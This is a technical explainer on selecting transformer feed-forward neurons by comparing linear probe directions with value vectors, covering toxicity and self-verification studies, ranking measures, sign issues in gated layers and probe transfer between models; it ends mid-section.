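# Identifying feed-forward neurons that drive transformer predictions by comparing probes with value vectors

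## Feed-forward neurons, value vectors and linear probes

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind almost all current language models, produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It scores every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. Much of the computation happens in feed-forward layers, each made up of thousands of small units called neurons. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain a model's outputs from its internal computation, often want to know which neurons drive a given prediction. One way to find candidates uses a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept in the model's internal state. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, called its value vector, to that same state, and the researchers pick the neurons whose value vectors are closest in direction to the probe.

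GPT-2 medium is a small model by present standards. After the words "You are such a piece of", its most probable next token is a swear word, ahead of "work", "trash" and "garbage". The model has 24 feed-forward layers of 4,096 neurons each, 98,304 in all, and the problem is to find which neurons made the swear word more probable. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, took 295 prompts that GPT-2 medium continued with that same swear word and estimated the word's probability after every attention layer and every feed-forward layer. The largest increases all came at feed-forward layers, which is a reason to look at feed-forward neurons in particular.

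### The hidden state as a running sum

For each token in the text, the model holds a vector called the hidden state, which has 1,024 numbers in GPT-2 medium. It starts as an embedding, a vector the model has learned for that token. Each layer then computes a new vector from the hidden state and adds it to the hidden state. Attention layers also use the hidden states of other tokens, while feed-forward layers process each token position separately. Because layers only add, a layer can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its opposite. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the name "residual stream" for this running sum.

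To choose the next token, the model scores each token in the vocabulary by taking the dot product of the last hidden state and that token's output embedding. The score is large when the two vectors point the same way. Each layer adds to the hidden state, and the dot product of a sum equals the sum of the dot products, so one can split a token's score into each layer's contribution, apart from a normalization step discussed below.

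The same splitting works inside a feed-forward layer. In GPT-2 such a layer consists of two matrices with a nonlinear function σ between them. Call row i of the first matrix kᵢ, the key vector of neuron i, and row i of the second matrix vᵢ, its value vector. For a hidden state x, which GPT-2 normalizes before the layer reads it, the neuron computes its activation

mᵢ = σ(kᵢ·x)

and the layer's output is

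FFN(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ = Σᵢ mᵢvᵢ

plus a constant bias vector, which most papers leave out. Getting from the matrices to the sum takes only a regrouping of terms: a list of activations times a matrix gives the rows of that matrix, each scaled by one activation, added together. The decomposition is therefore exact. The value vectors stay the same for every input, and the input decides only how much of each one the layer adds.

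The first transformers used the rectified linear unit (ReLU) for σ. With ReLU, an activation is zero or positive, so a neuron can add its value vector but never subtract it. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smoother function that is slightly negative for some inputs.

### Gated layers

Most recent open models compute the activation in another way. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested layers with three matrices instead of two, in which each neuron reads the hidden state twice and multiplies the results:

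mᵢ = φ(gᵢ·x) × (uᵢ·x)

Here gᵢ is the neuron's gate vector, uᵢ its linear input vector, and φ a nonlinear function. The layer is called SwiGLU when φ is Swish (a number times its own sigmoid) and GEGLU when φ is GELU. Shazeer cut the number of neurons by a third to keep the parameter count level, and log-perplexity on held-out text, a measure of prediction error, still fell from 1.677 with ReLU to 1.636 with SwiGLU. He offered no explanation for the gain. SwiGLU is now standard, and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, Qwen 3, DeepSeek-V2 and Kimi K2 among the models that use it. Mistral-7B also uses it, according to *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025), and Gemma uses GEGLU.

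The output is still Σᵢ mᵢvᵢ, so the same decomposition applies. However, Gerstner and Schütze point out that a gated neuron can have a strongly negative activation, when the gate reading is large and positive while the linear reading is large and negative. The neuron then subtracts its value vector. They also note that flipping the signs of both uᵢ and vᵢ leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged. The direction of a gated neuron's value vector alone therefore doesn't determine whether the neuron pushes towards a concept or away from it.

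In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) found a neuron in layer 27 of a model built on Qwen2.5-3B whose value vector lies close to the embeddings of tokens meaning "optimism", "safely" and "fortunate". The negated vector lies close to the embeddings of tokens meaning "failure", "bad" and "mistake". The neuron can promote either group, depending on the sign of its activation.

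### From value vectors to token scores

Suppose that neuron i adds mᵢvᵢ to a hidden state x, and write eₜ for the output embedding of token t. The token's score becomes

eₜ·(x + mᵢvᵢ) = eₜ·x + mᵢ(eₜ·vᵢ)

so the neuron has changed it by mᵢ(eₜ·vᵢ). The model turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their total, which means that differences in score act as ratios of probability. A change of 0.7 roughly doubles a token's odds against a token whose score the neuron leaves alone. The factor eₜ·vᵢ depends only on the weights. One can compute it for the whole vocabulary without running the model and sort the tokens by it, which gives a list of what the neuron promotes whenever its activation is positive. This is vocabulary projection. Applied to hidden states instead of value vectors, it goes by the name logit lens, and Lee, Bai and colleagues used it for their 295 prompts.

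The formula leaves out two things. First, GPT-2 normalizes the hidden state before computing the scores, and the normalization depends on the whole sum, so a neuron's share of the final score is not exactly mᵢ(eₜ·vᵢ). Second, the formula covers only the neuron's direct effect on the output. Later layers also take the neuron's output as input, and they may strengthen it, cancel it or use it to compute something else.

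How well the projection works also depends on the layer and the model. The projection assumes that early layers represent information in the same directions as the last layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions for the BLOOM and GPT-Neo model families, and that features can be represented differently from layer to layer. If an early neuron yields a meaningless list of tokens, the projection may therefore be the cause rather than the neuron.

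### What people found in the vectors

The terms "key" and "value" come from a comparison with memory. A key vector matches certain inputs, and the value vector is what the layer then retrieves. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) traces the comparison back to Vaswani and colleagues, who introduced the transformer. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) examined what the memories contain. They used a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles and sampled 160 of its 65,536 feed-forward neurons, ten per layer. For each sampled neuron, they collected the 25 text fragments from the training data that activated it most, and graduate students searched these for recurring patterns.

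The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Patterns in the lower layers were mostly shallow, such as fragments ending in the word "substitutes", while those in the upper layers more often involved a topic, such as television shows.

The value vectors were harder to match with a prediction. The team checked whether the top token in each vector's vocabulary projection was also the next word in the fragment that activated the neuron most. In layers 1 to 10 this almost never happened. From layer 11 the share of matches rose to about 3.5%, which is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance but still a small minority of neurons. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token differed from the top token of every neuron in it. A search for the one neuron behind an insult will therefore probably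 find many neurons contributing.

Two years later, in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) tested the weaker hypothesis that a value vector promotes a set of related tokens, not necessarily the exact next word. They drew ten random value vectors per layer from the same Wikipedia model and from the 12-layer version of GPT-2, 280 vectors in all, and gave annotators the 30 highest-scoring tokens for each. A pattern counted if at least four of the 30 tokens shared it. One GPT-2 vector, for example, had "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda" near the top. As a control, the annotators also examined random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real ones.

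| | Wikipedia model | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Top tokens that fit a concept, value vectors | 55.1% | 36.7% |
| Top tokens that fit a concept, random vectors | 22.7% | 16% |
| Top tokens that fit a concept, whole layer outputs | 19.7% | 11.8% |
| Concepts per value vector, on average | 1.5 | 1.1 |

(The rows for value vectors and layer outputs leave out concepts that consist of stopwords or punctuation.)

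These percentages are shares of tokens, not of value vectors. In GPT-2, a little over a third of the top tokens belonged to some concept. The random vectors provide a baseline, since people who search 30 words for patterns will find a few even in noise. The real vectors score more than twice as high. Geva and colleagues think the true figures are higher, because annotators miss patterns that need context or specialist knowledge. The low figures for whole layer outputs support breaking those outputs into value vectors, since adding up thousands of vectors obscures what each one promotes.

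The team also normalized the value vectors before projecting them. The resulting top-30 lists overlapped with the original ones by 64.5% on average, so most of the promoted tokens stayed the same. Because the test considers each vector separately, it provides little information about how strongly a neuron changes the final score.

Geva and colleagues ranked the neurons in each layer by how much they add while the model is running, measured as the absolute activation times the length of the value vector. The ten largest typically make up only about 5% of the layer's total, so most of it comes from many smaller contributions. But the largest neurons can still strongly affect the score of the token the model ends up choosing. In a 24-layer GPT-2, the team examined the points where that token first became the model's top-ranked token and stayed there. The strongest push from any of the ten largest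 neurons raised the token's score by 8.5 points on average, compared with 0.2 from ten random neurons.

### Linear probes

Vocabulary projection can show that a neuron promotes certain words. But toxicity, or the correctness of a calculation, has no single token that stands for it, and so researchers learn a direction for the concept from examples. A linear probe gives a hidden state h the score

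s = w·h + b

and converts it into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), that the concept is present. The vector w is the probe direction and b is a constant. To train a probe, one runs the model on labelled texts, stores the hidden states, and adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels. The language model's own weights stay fixed. Accuracy is the share of correct answers on texts held back from training, and one should compare it with the share of the most common label. If nine texts in ten are harmless, a probe that calls everything harmless already scores 90%.

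Lee, Bai and colleagues used 561,808 online comments labeled toxic or non-toxic for their toxicity probe and kept a tenth of them for validation. They trained the probe on the last layer's hidden states, averaged over all tokens of each comment, and it reached 94% accuracy. Lee, Sun and colleagues trained a separate probe at every layer of a model that solves arithmetic puzzles. Each probe predicted from the hidden state whether the model had just found a solution, and accuracy usually stayed above 90% beyond the first few layers.

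A probe's high accuracy shows that the concept can be read from the hidden state, but not that the model uses it, as the Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, also warns in its online teaching material. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) shows that classifiers can score well even on a model that has learned nothing. The classifiers were trained on the activations of feed-forward neurons to detect properties of a text such as its sentiment. They scored 0.827 in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and 0.798 in a transformer with random weights. For Llama-3.1-8B the figures were 0.876 and 0.837. Random weights presumably preserve the input words in a scrambled form that a classifier can learn to decode. These classifiers read activations rather than hidden states, but the same caution applies to both.

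The earlier algebra also holds with the probe direction w in place of eₜ, so neuron i changes the probe's score by mᵢ(w·vᵢ), its probe contribution. Comparing w with the value vectors, usually by cosine similarity, is therefore a plausible way to search for neurons.

### Three meanings of "drives"

The claim that a neuron drives a prediction may mean that the neuron writes towards the concept, so that its value vector has a large dot product with the probe direction or with the embeddings of the relevant tokens. This can be checked from the weights alone. The claim may also mean that the neuron is active when the concept matters, and checking this requires running the model on suitable texts and recording mᵢ. Or it may mean that changing the neuron changes the output, which can be tested by intervening on the neuron, for instance by setting its activation to zero.

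Neurons can meet one of these conditions and fail another. Lee, Bai and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 medium to avoid toxic text. Afterwards, the value vectors that promote toxicity had barely changed, but their neurons were less active and the model produced less toxic text. Lee, Sun and colleagues switched off the neurons they had identified with probes as writing "solution found". The word the model uses to confirm a solution remained the most likely next word, but its probability fell from 0.98 to 0.70 according to the paper's text, or 0.54 according to a figure caption.

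An intervention can also succeed with neurons that had no part in the original behaviour. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues picked ten value vectors in GPT-2 that promote words like "safe" and "thank", and held their activations at 3, a high value, while the model continued prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, though general prediction got somewhat worse (perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3). These neurons can clearly change what GPT-2 writes, but the team did not measure whether they affected its output on those prompts before the intervention.

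## How neurons are selected with a probe

The procedure starts with labelled text and produces a short list of neurons to test. Lee, Bai and colleagues used it to look for neurons that promote toxic words, and later studies changed one or more of its steps.

1. Collect texts and label each one for the concept. This step can require a lot of human work, though not always. Lee, Sun and colleagues obtained 327,680 labelled examples automatically, because their puzzle-solving model writes "this works" or "not" after every attempt and a program can take the label from that.
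2. Run the model once on each text and store the hidden state at a chosen layer and token position. The result is a table with one row per text. For the comments that Lee, Bai and colleagues used and one layer of GPT-2 medium, it holds about 575 million numbers, or 2.3 gigabytes at four bytes each.
3. Train the probe on the table and the labels. The result is the probe direction w. This is cheap, since a probe for GPT-2 medium has only about a thousand weights and the language model doesn't need to run again.
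4. Compute the cosine similarity between w and the value vector of every neuron, cᵢ = (w·vᵢ) / (|w| |vᵢ|). The inputs are w and the output matrices of the feed-forward layers, and the result is one number between −1 and 1 per neuron. No text and no forward pass (a run of the model on an input) is necessary. In GPT-2 medium the dot products take about 100 million multiplications, half of what the feed-forward layers perform for a single token.
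5. Sort the neurons by cᵢ and keep the top N.
6. Compute the vocabulary projection of each selected value vector and inspect the highest-scoring tokens. The computation is trivial, but someone has to read the lists.
7. Change the selected neurons, or the directions they write, while the model generates text, and measure what happens to the output. This needs new forward passes for every prompt and every variant of the intervention. Lee, Sun and colleagues used 300 puzzles and let the model generate 100 tokens for each; their experiments on the 3-billion-parameter model fitted on a single GPU.

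Steps 4 and 5 use only the weights and the probe, so a neuron can rank at the top even if it is never active on relevant text. The intervention in step 7 also differs between studies. Lee, Bai and colleagues subtracted a scaled copy of one vector from the last layer's hidden state, whether or not the neuron was active at the time, which tests the direction more than the neuron. Lee, Sun and colleagues tested the selected neurons themselves by setting their activations to zero.

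### Layer and token position

Lee, Bai and colleagues compared their single last-layer probe with the value vectors of all 24 layers. Averaging over all tokens of a comment suits a label for the whole comment, since the offensive word may be anywhere in it. But comparing a last-layer direction with value vectors from layer 12 assumes, as vocabulary projection does, that the concept has roughly the same direction in both layers.

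Two later studies kept this design. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) applied it to GPT-2 medium, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. (DPO, direct preference optimization, fine-tunes a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.) *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024) applied it to mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters. That study's probe was 94.3% accurate, but about 90% of the labelled comments were non-toxic, so labelling every comment non-toxic would already be about 90% accurate.

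Lee, Sun and colleagues compared each layer's probe only with that layer's value vectors, which avoids the assumption about directions. They took the hidden state at a single token, just after the model had written the result of an attempt. The next token is an opening bracket whether the attempt succeeded or failed, and the verdict comes right after the bracket. The probe therefore can't reach high accuracy just by detecting the next token.

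In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) also trained probes at every layer, but to predict numbers instead of classes. They gave Llama-2 models the names of places, people, artworks and news stories, stored the hidden state at the last token of each name, and predicted latitude and longitude or a date. Their method was ridge regression, which has a closed formula:

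W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

Here A is the table of hidden states, Y holds the true coordinates or dates, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets how strongly the method penalizes large weights. The probe's predictions got worse when ten random tokens preceded a name. For headlines, they improved when the researchers added a full stop and used the hidden state at that token. A probe may therefore perform poorly because the token was badly chosen, even if the model represents the concept.

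### How many neurons, and which weights

Lee, Bai and colleagues kept 128 neurons, or 0.13% of those in GPT-2 medium, and report similar results with other numbers. Yang and colleagues kept 256 to allow for larger models, and also saw similar results with 128. Both numbers are conventions, and a fixed cutoff selects that many neurons even if none of them has a high cosine similarity with the probe.

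Lee, Sun and colleagues instead kept 50 neurons per layer for each of the two classes, "solution found" and "no solution", which gave about 3,600 neurons, or 0.9% of those in the model. Ranking within layers makes sense because cosines with different probes are hard to compare. The drawback is that this method selects as many neurons from layers where the concept is barely present as from any other layer. Most of the selected neurons with interpretable token lists were in the second half of the model. A ranking over the whole model doesn't fix the number of neurons per layer, and the seven value vectors that Lee, Bai and colleagues print as examples all come from layers 12 to 19.

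Selecting only the neurons with the highest cosines also misses those at the bottom of the ranking, whose value vectors point away from the probe. Yang and colleagues checked these too and found vectors in all four models that promote swear words when multiplied by −1. In gated layers, where activations can be strongly negative, such a neuron may push towards the concept as strongly as one from the top of the ranking.

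One can also compare the probe with a neuron's input weights, and Gurnee and Tegmark searched input weights as well as output weights. A neuron whose key vector resembles the probe direction responds to the concept, but it may write something unrelated, such as a word that often follows old dates. Only a match with the value vector fits the claim that a neuron promotes the concept, because such a neuron writes the concept, even though it may respond to something else. *The Psychology of an AI Hacker* (2026) uses input weights in a model with 9,216 neurons per layer. It projects a direction for calm through the gate vectors of later layers and marks the neurons whose result is more than three standard deviations out, as measured on random directions. The paper treats the outcome as a static diagnostic of sensitivity. It indicates which gates the direction would open or close if present, but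 does not measure activity.

### Adding a second filter

Li and colleagues added a filter based on activity. They took the 100 value vectors closest to their toxicity probe, gave the model English prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, and averaged each neuron's activation over the next 20 tokens. They kept only the 36 neurons with a positive average as the "actual sources of toxicity". The other 64 have value vectors that point towards toxicity, so selection by cosine similarity alone would have included them, but on average they did not write in that direction on these prompts.

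The filter requires only one set of generations, which takes far less compute than testing each neuron separately. However, averaging over prompts can obscure neurons that are active on only a few of them. The filter also doesn't account for the size of the activation, so a neuron with a tiny positive activation passes even though it barely changes the hidden state.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) filters components by gradient, which estimates how much a small change in a component would change the output. Its components are sparse autoencoder features rather than neurons. These features are learned directions that express a hidden state as a sum of a few active parts. In a task where the model judged statements true or false, switching off features that ranked high for both the probe and the gradient changed its answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many were switched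 off. Switching off an equal number of features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6% of answers, and switching off random features changed 1%. If neurons behave like these features, ranking them by similarity to a probe would do better than chance but would include many that have little effect on the output.

*NEAT* (2025) locates neurons with an average of hidden states instead of a trained probe. It averages the last layer's hidden states over all tokens of the example texts for a concept, and scores a neuron's importance by switching it off. This requires no negative examples, but the average also contains whatever the hidden states of all texts have in common, which a probe trained on two classes can learn to exclude.

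| Study | Direction for the concept | Components kept | Further filter or check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee, Bai and colleagues | Toxicity probe on the last layer, averaged over tokens | Top 128 value vectors in the model | Token lists |
| Yang and colleagues | Same design, in four models | Top 256 value vectors in the model | GPT-4o judges the top ten tokens |
| Li and colleagues | Same design, in mGPT | Top 100 value vectors in the model | Positive average activation on toxic prompts |
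| Lee, Sun and colleagues | One probe per layer, at the token after each attempt | Top 50 value vectors per class and layer | Token lists |
| Gurnee and Tegmark | One regression per layer, at the last token of a name | Neurons with the most similar input or output weights | Comparison with true places and dates |
| *NEAT* | Average last-layer hidden state of example texts | Neurons located with that average | Effect of switching a neuron off |
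| *The Psychology of an AI Hacker* | Direction for calm | Gate vectors beyond a threshold | Random directions set the threshold |
| *Decodability is Not Causality* | Probe for true and false statements | Sparse autoencoder features | Gradient of the output |

### Splitting the selected vectors into themes

Toxic text includes insults, threats and sexual language, and a single probe direction lumps them together. Lee, Bai and colleagues tried to separate them with singular value decomposition. They stacked the 128 selected value vectors into a matrix and computed its main directions. The first is the unit vector u that makes the sum of squared dot products

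(v₁·u)² + (v₂·u)² + … + (v₁₂₈·u)²

as large as possible. The second does the same among all vectors perpendicular to the first, and so on. In GPT-2 medium the first direction promotes profanity and insults, the second sexual terms, and the third sexual terms that mostly refer to women. The team attributes the gendered character of the third to the dataset and the model.

The sign of each direction the method finds is arbitrary, since u and −u give the same sum, so one has to look at the tokens to know which way is toxic. Long value vectors count for more than short ones unless one normalizes them first. The directions must also be perpendicular, but the model may not represent insults and sexual language in perpendicular directions.

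Yang and colleagues repeated the decomposition on GPT-2 medium and wanted to use the top three directions, instead of the probe, to sort neurons into those that write towards toxicity and those that write away from it. But most value vectors pointed towards toxicity along one direction and away from it along another, so they went back to the single probe and left the subspace for later work. A single direction is easier to use, but the mixed results suggest that this is partly because it ignores real differences between kinds of toxicity.

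### A direction made from token embeddings

The labelled texts are the most laborious part of the procedure, and Yang and colleagues also tested a version without them. They chose five swear words and five friendly words ("hello", "thanks", "friend", "peace" and "welcome"), averaged the embeddings of each group, and used the difference as the concept direction:

w = average of toxic embeddings − average of friendly embeddings

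This replaces the first three steps, so the whole selection needs only the model's weights and ten words. The team tested the direction by slightly changing the activations of many neurons at once, and described the results as comparable to those with a trained probe. However, the trained probe lowered toxicity further in all twelve reported combinations of model and setting.

If this version uses output embeddings, w·vᵢ is the neuron's average score for the five swear words minus its average score for the five friendly words. Apart from the division by length, ranking neurons by w therefore amounts to ranking them by vocabulary projection on the ten chosen tokens. The method is quick and transparent, but it works only for concepts that a few words can capture. It can also miss neurons that contribute to toxicity through later layers without directly promoting any swear word.

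### Carrying a probe from one model to another

A probe trained on one model does not fit another, because the hidden states may have different sizes and each model uses its own directions. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, propose a conversion they call Emb2Emb. It relies on the fact that models with the same tokenizer have an output embedding for each of the same tokens. One samples 100,000 tokens and finds the matrix A that makes

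Σₜ |A eₜ − e′ₜ|²

as small as possible, where eₜ is the embedding of token t in the first model and e′ₜ its embedding in the second. This is ordinary least squares. The converted direction is w′ = Aw. Suppose w is close to a weighted sum of certain token embeddings in the first model. Because A is linear, it turns w into roughly the same weighted sum of the second model's embeddings.

This works only if the two models' embeddings are arranged alike. To check this, the team took 20,000 tokens, computed the cosine between every pair of their embeddings within each model, and correlated the results across models. The correlations were high for most models within the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families but low for Gemma 2. In Llama 3 models with separate input and output embeddings, only the output embeddings matched. The team then tested the conversion on steering vectors, which are added to a model's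 hidden state to change its behaviour. In most cases, vectors from the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 had effects on the 8-billion version similar to those of its own vectors.

Lee, Sun and colleagues used Emb2Emb to transfer their verification probe to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a general reasoning model, and selected neurons in that model without training a new probe. Some of the neurons they found promote words like "success" and "solved", and others promote words like "cannot" and "never".

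However, a probe and a steering vector do different jobs, and the difference affects the conversion. A steering vector is something one adds to a hidden state, so it should transform as hidden states do. A probe computes a dot product with the hidden state. If a matrix H turns the second model's hidden states h′ into the first model's, the probe's score is

w·(Hh′) = (Hᵀw)·h′

so the probe that gives the same scores in the second model is Hᵀw, not Aw. The two point the same way if the conversion preserves lengths and angles, and otherwise they may differ. *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (2023) uses the transposed form when it transfers a steering matrix from GPT-2 large to models between 124 million and 6 billion parameters, since that matrix enters the token scores through dot products. For selecting neurons, it would be worth computing both versions and checking how far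 the two rankings agree.

### Why the token lists are weak evidence

Even if the selected neurons turn out to promote swear words, the selection may not have worked. People find patterns in word lists easily, and annotators working for Geva, Caciularu and colleagues found them even with random vectors. A reader who already knows that a list is supposed to be about toxicity will probably see a pattern more readily. Papers also print only a few lists. Lee, Bai and colleagues show seven of their 128 vectors, and Lee, Sun and colleagues show seven of about 3,600. These examples establish that such neurons exist, but not how common they are among those selected.

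The lists are also not independent of the selection. Write ŵ for the probe direction scaled to length 1, and split each value vector into a part along ŵ and a part rᵢ perpendicular to it:

vᵢ = |vᵢ| (cᵢŵ + rᵢ)

The neuron's score for token t is then

eₜ·vᵢ = |vᵢ| (cᵢ(eₜ·ŵ) + eₜ·rᵢ)

The first term ranks the tokens exactly as the probe direction does, and step 5 picks the neurons with the largest cᵢ. Swear words are at the top of the projection of GPT-2's toxicity probe, so they will tend to be at the top for the selected neurons too, even if the model never uses those neurons to produce an insult. With a direction made from token embeddings, the check is almost entirely circular, because the swear words defined the ranking.

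The second term is new information, and it dominates the list when cᵢ is small. This is presumably why the lists differ so much between neurons and why many contain no toxic tokens. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o check the tokens and counted a neuron as toxic if any of its ten top tokens was. Even by this lenient standard, they found only 59 toxic neurons in GPT-2 medium, 14 in Mistral-7B, 7 in Llama-3.1-8B and 3 in Gemma-2-2B, compared with the 256 they selected by cosine in each model.

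Discarding the rest would be a mistake, though. When the team gave the neurons in Mistral the activations they have after preference fine-tuning, the 14 neurons with toxic tokens accounted for 0.6% of the drop in toxicity that fine-tuning achieved, and the full 256 for 16.5%. The clarity of a neuron's token list is therefore not a reliable sign of whether the neuron matters.

A list of a neuron's top ten tokens may also show one of its themes and miss the others. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) splits value vectors into several "channels", each with its own group of tokens. One channel of neuron 9005 promotes "wasn't", "didn't", "can't" and similar words. The researchers fed the neuron's value vector into the model in place of a token's embedding and let the model generate text from it. About 18% of the resulting tokens belonged to the channel's group. Removing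 the channel from the vector reduced the share to about 2%, while removing an unrelated channel left it near 18%.

A fairer version of the check would mix the lists of selected neurons with those of neurons from the middle of the ranking, and ask a reader who doesn't know which is which to sort them. Gurnee and Tegmark tested their neurons without word lists, by projecting the hidden states for thousands of names onto the neurons' weights and comparing the results with the true locations and dates. For one neuron in Llama-2-7B, the correlation with the release dates of songs, films and books was 0.77. Their neurons were also chosen for resembling the probe, so some correlation was likely, but the result at least doesn't depend on what a reader expects to see.

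## What cosine similarity measures and what it leaves out

A dot product equals the two lengths times the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so the probe contribution of neuron i splits into four factors:

mᵢ(w·vᵢ) = mᵢ |w| |vᵢ| cos(w, vᵢ)

Ranking neurons by cosine similarity keeps only the last of these four factors. Leaving out |w| doesn't change the ranking for a single probe, because |w| is the same for every neuron. But the length of the value vector |vᵢ| and the activation mᵢ differ from neuron to neuron, and together they determine how far the neuron moves the hidden state. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues instead ranked neurons by |mᵢ| |vᵢ|, which keeps those two factors, apart from the sign of the activation, and ignores direction.

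### Four measures

Unlike cosine similarity, the dot product w·vᵢ includes the length of the value vector, and it still requires no text. The probe contribution mᵢ(w·vᵢ) also includes the neuron's activation mᵢ, so it requires at least one forward pass. This is how much the probe's score would fall if one set that activation to zero and left everything else in the model unchanged.

The last measure compares two kinds of text. Write mᵢ(concept) for the neuron's average activation on texts that involve the concept and mᵢ(neutral) for its average on texts that don't. The change in contribution is

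Δᵢ = (mᵢ(concept) − mᵢ(neutral)) (w·vᵢ)

Yang and colleagues apply almost the same formula to two models instead of two sets of texts. They subtract each neuron's contribution after preference fine-tuning from its contribution before, using activations averaged over 1,199 prompts and 20 generated tokens per prompt. They also scale the probe to length 1, so the length of the trained weight vector doesn't affect the results.

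Three invented neurons show how much the choice matters. The probe has length 1.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of value vector | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Cosine with the probe | 0.60 | 0.25 | −0.40 |
| Dot product with the probe | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.40 |
| Activation on concept texts | 0.1 | 1.5 | −0.2 |
| Probe contribution | 0.03 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| Activation on neutral texts | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
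| Change in contribution | 0.03 | 0 | 0.28 |

Ranked by cosine similarity, the order is A, B, C, and by dot product it is B, A, C. Ranked by contribution to the probe's score, the order is B, C, A, and B's contribution is 25 times A's. Neuron C is last in both rankings that use only the weights, but its activation and dot product are both negative, so their product is positive, and it raises the score more than A does.

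Ranking the neurons by change in contribution gives a fourth order, C, A, B. Neuron B is equally active on all texts, so it can't explain why the score is higher on some of them, but removing it would still lower the score by 0.75. The plain contribution is therefore suited to finding neurons that add to the score overall, and the change in contribution to finding those that raise it when the concept appears.

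If the probe takes the hidden state directly as input, the contributions of all parts of the model add up to its score, apart from a constant, as they do for token scores. One can then calculate the selected neurons' share of the score from their contributions, but not from their cosine similarities, which don't add up to it.

Cosine similarity ignores the length of the value vector, which can be an advantage over the dot product in gated layers. A gated neuron's activation is φ(gᵢ·x) × (uᵢ·x), so multiplying uᵢ by 10 makes the activation ten times as large, and dividing vᵢ by 10 cancels this out. The neuron's output stays the same, but the dot product of its value vector with the probe falls by a factor of ten. The length of a gated neuron's value vector therefore means little without the activation. Flipping the signs of both uᵢ and vᵢ also leaves the output unchanged, but it reverses the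 sign of both the cosine similarity and the dot product, since these measures use only the weights.

| Measure | Needs text | Order in the example | Unaffected by rescaling a gated neuron | Unaffected by flipping its signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | No | A, B, C | Yes | No |
| Dot product | No | B, A, C | No | No |
| Probe contribution | Yes | B, C, A | Yes | Yes |
| Change in contribution | Yes | C, A, B | Yes | Yes |

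The two measures that require text depend on the chosen prompts, and like the others they cover only the direct effect on the probe.

Yang and colleagues partly tested whether cosine similarity can predict the activations it leaves out. Across all neurons in each of four models, they correlated cosine similarity to the toxicity probe with the shift in activation that fine-tuning caused. The correlations were between 0.001 and 0.004, practically zero. However, most neurons have a cosine near zero, so a pattern confined to the top hundred or so would hardly show up in this calculation.

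### The sign problem

Selection by cosine assumes that a neuron whose value vector points towards the concept also pushes towards it, which is true only when the activation is positive. GELU multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal variable is below that input, so its output is negative for every negative input, with a minimum of about −0.17. SiLU (also called Swish) goes down to about −0.28. An "inactive" GPT-2 neuron therefore usually has a slightly negative activation and adds a small multiple of −vᵢ.

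Yang and colleagues found that 87% of the neurons in GPT-2 medium have a negative average activation on prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. These include most of the 100 neurons closest to the toxicity probe by cosine similarity. On average, these neurons slightly lower the probe's score, even though selecting neurons by cosine similarity would identify them as the most likely sources of toxicity.

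An average can hide a brief burst of activity. A neuron with an activation of −0.1 on 19 tokens and 1.5 on the twentieth averages −0.02, and the twentieth token may be the one before the insult. Recording the highest activation for each prompt, along with the average, would distinguish these neurons from those that are never active.

Small negative activations are not always negligible either. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) reports an experiment that zeroed only the negative inputs to the nonlinearity in a particular group of neurons. Performance dropped sharply on two grammar tests and less on other tasks. A control experiment did the same to many more neurons outside the group, enough to harm general prediction equally. Performance on grammar remained largely intact, while performance on other tasks got worse. So, at least for grammar, some neurons contribute to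 performance when their inputs are negative.

The problem is larger in gated layers. Neuron C's activation of −0.2 in the example would be impossible in GPT-2, but a gated neuron's activation can go much lower. In each of the three gated models that Yang and colleagues examined, between 49.9% and 50.1% of the neurons have a negative average activation. They attribute negative activations to the smooth nonlinearities. That explains GPT-2 well, but in a gated layer the factor uᵢ·x can have either sign, so one would expect about half of the neurons to have a negative average even with a nonlinearity that never goes below zero.

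A gated neuron can push towards or away from the concept, depending on how its input weights uᵢ relate to its value vector vᵢ. Gerstner and Schütze measured this relation in 12 gated models. They call a neuron an enrichment neuron if uᵢ and vᵢ point in similar directions, because it adds more of what it detects, and a depletion neuron if they point in opposite directions, because it removes what it detects. In the "conditional" versions of both types, the gate vector responds to something else and controls whether the neuron acts.

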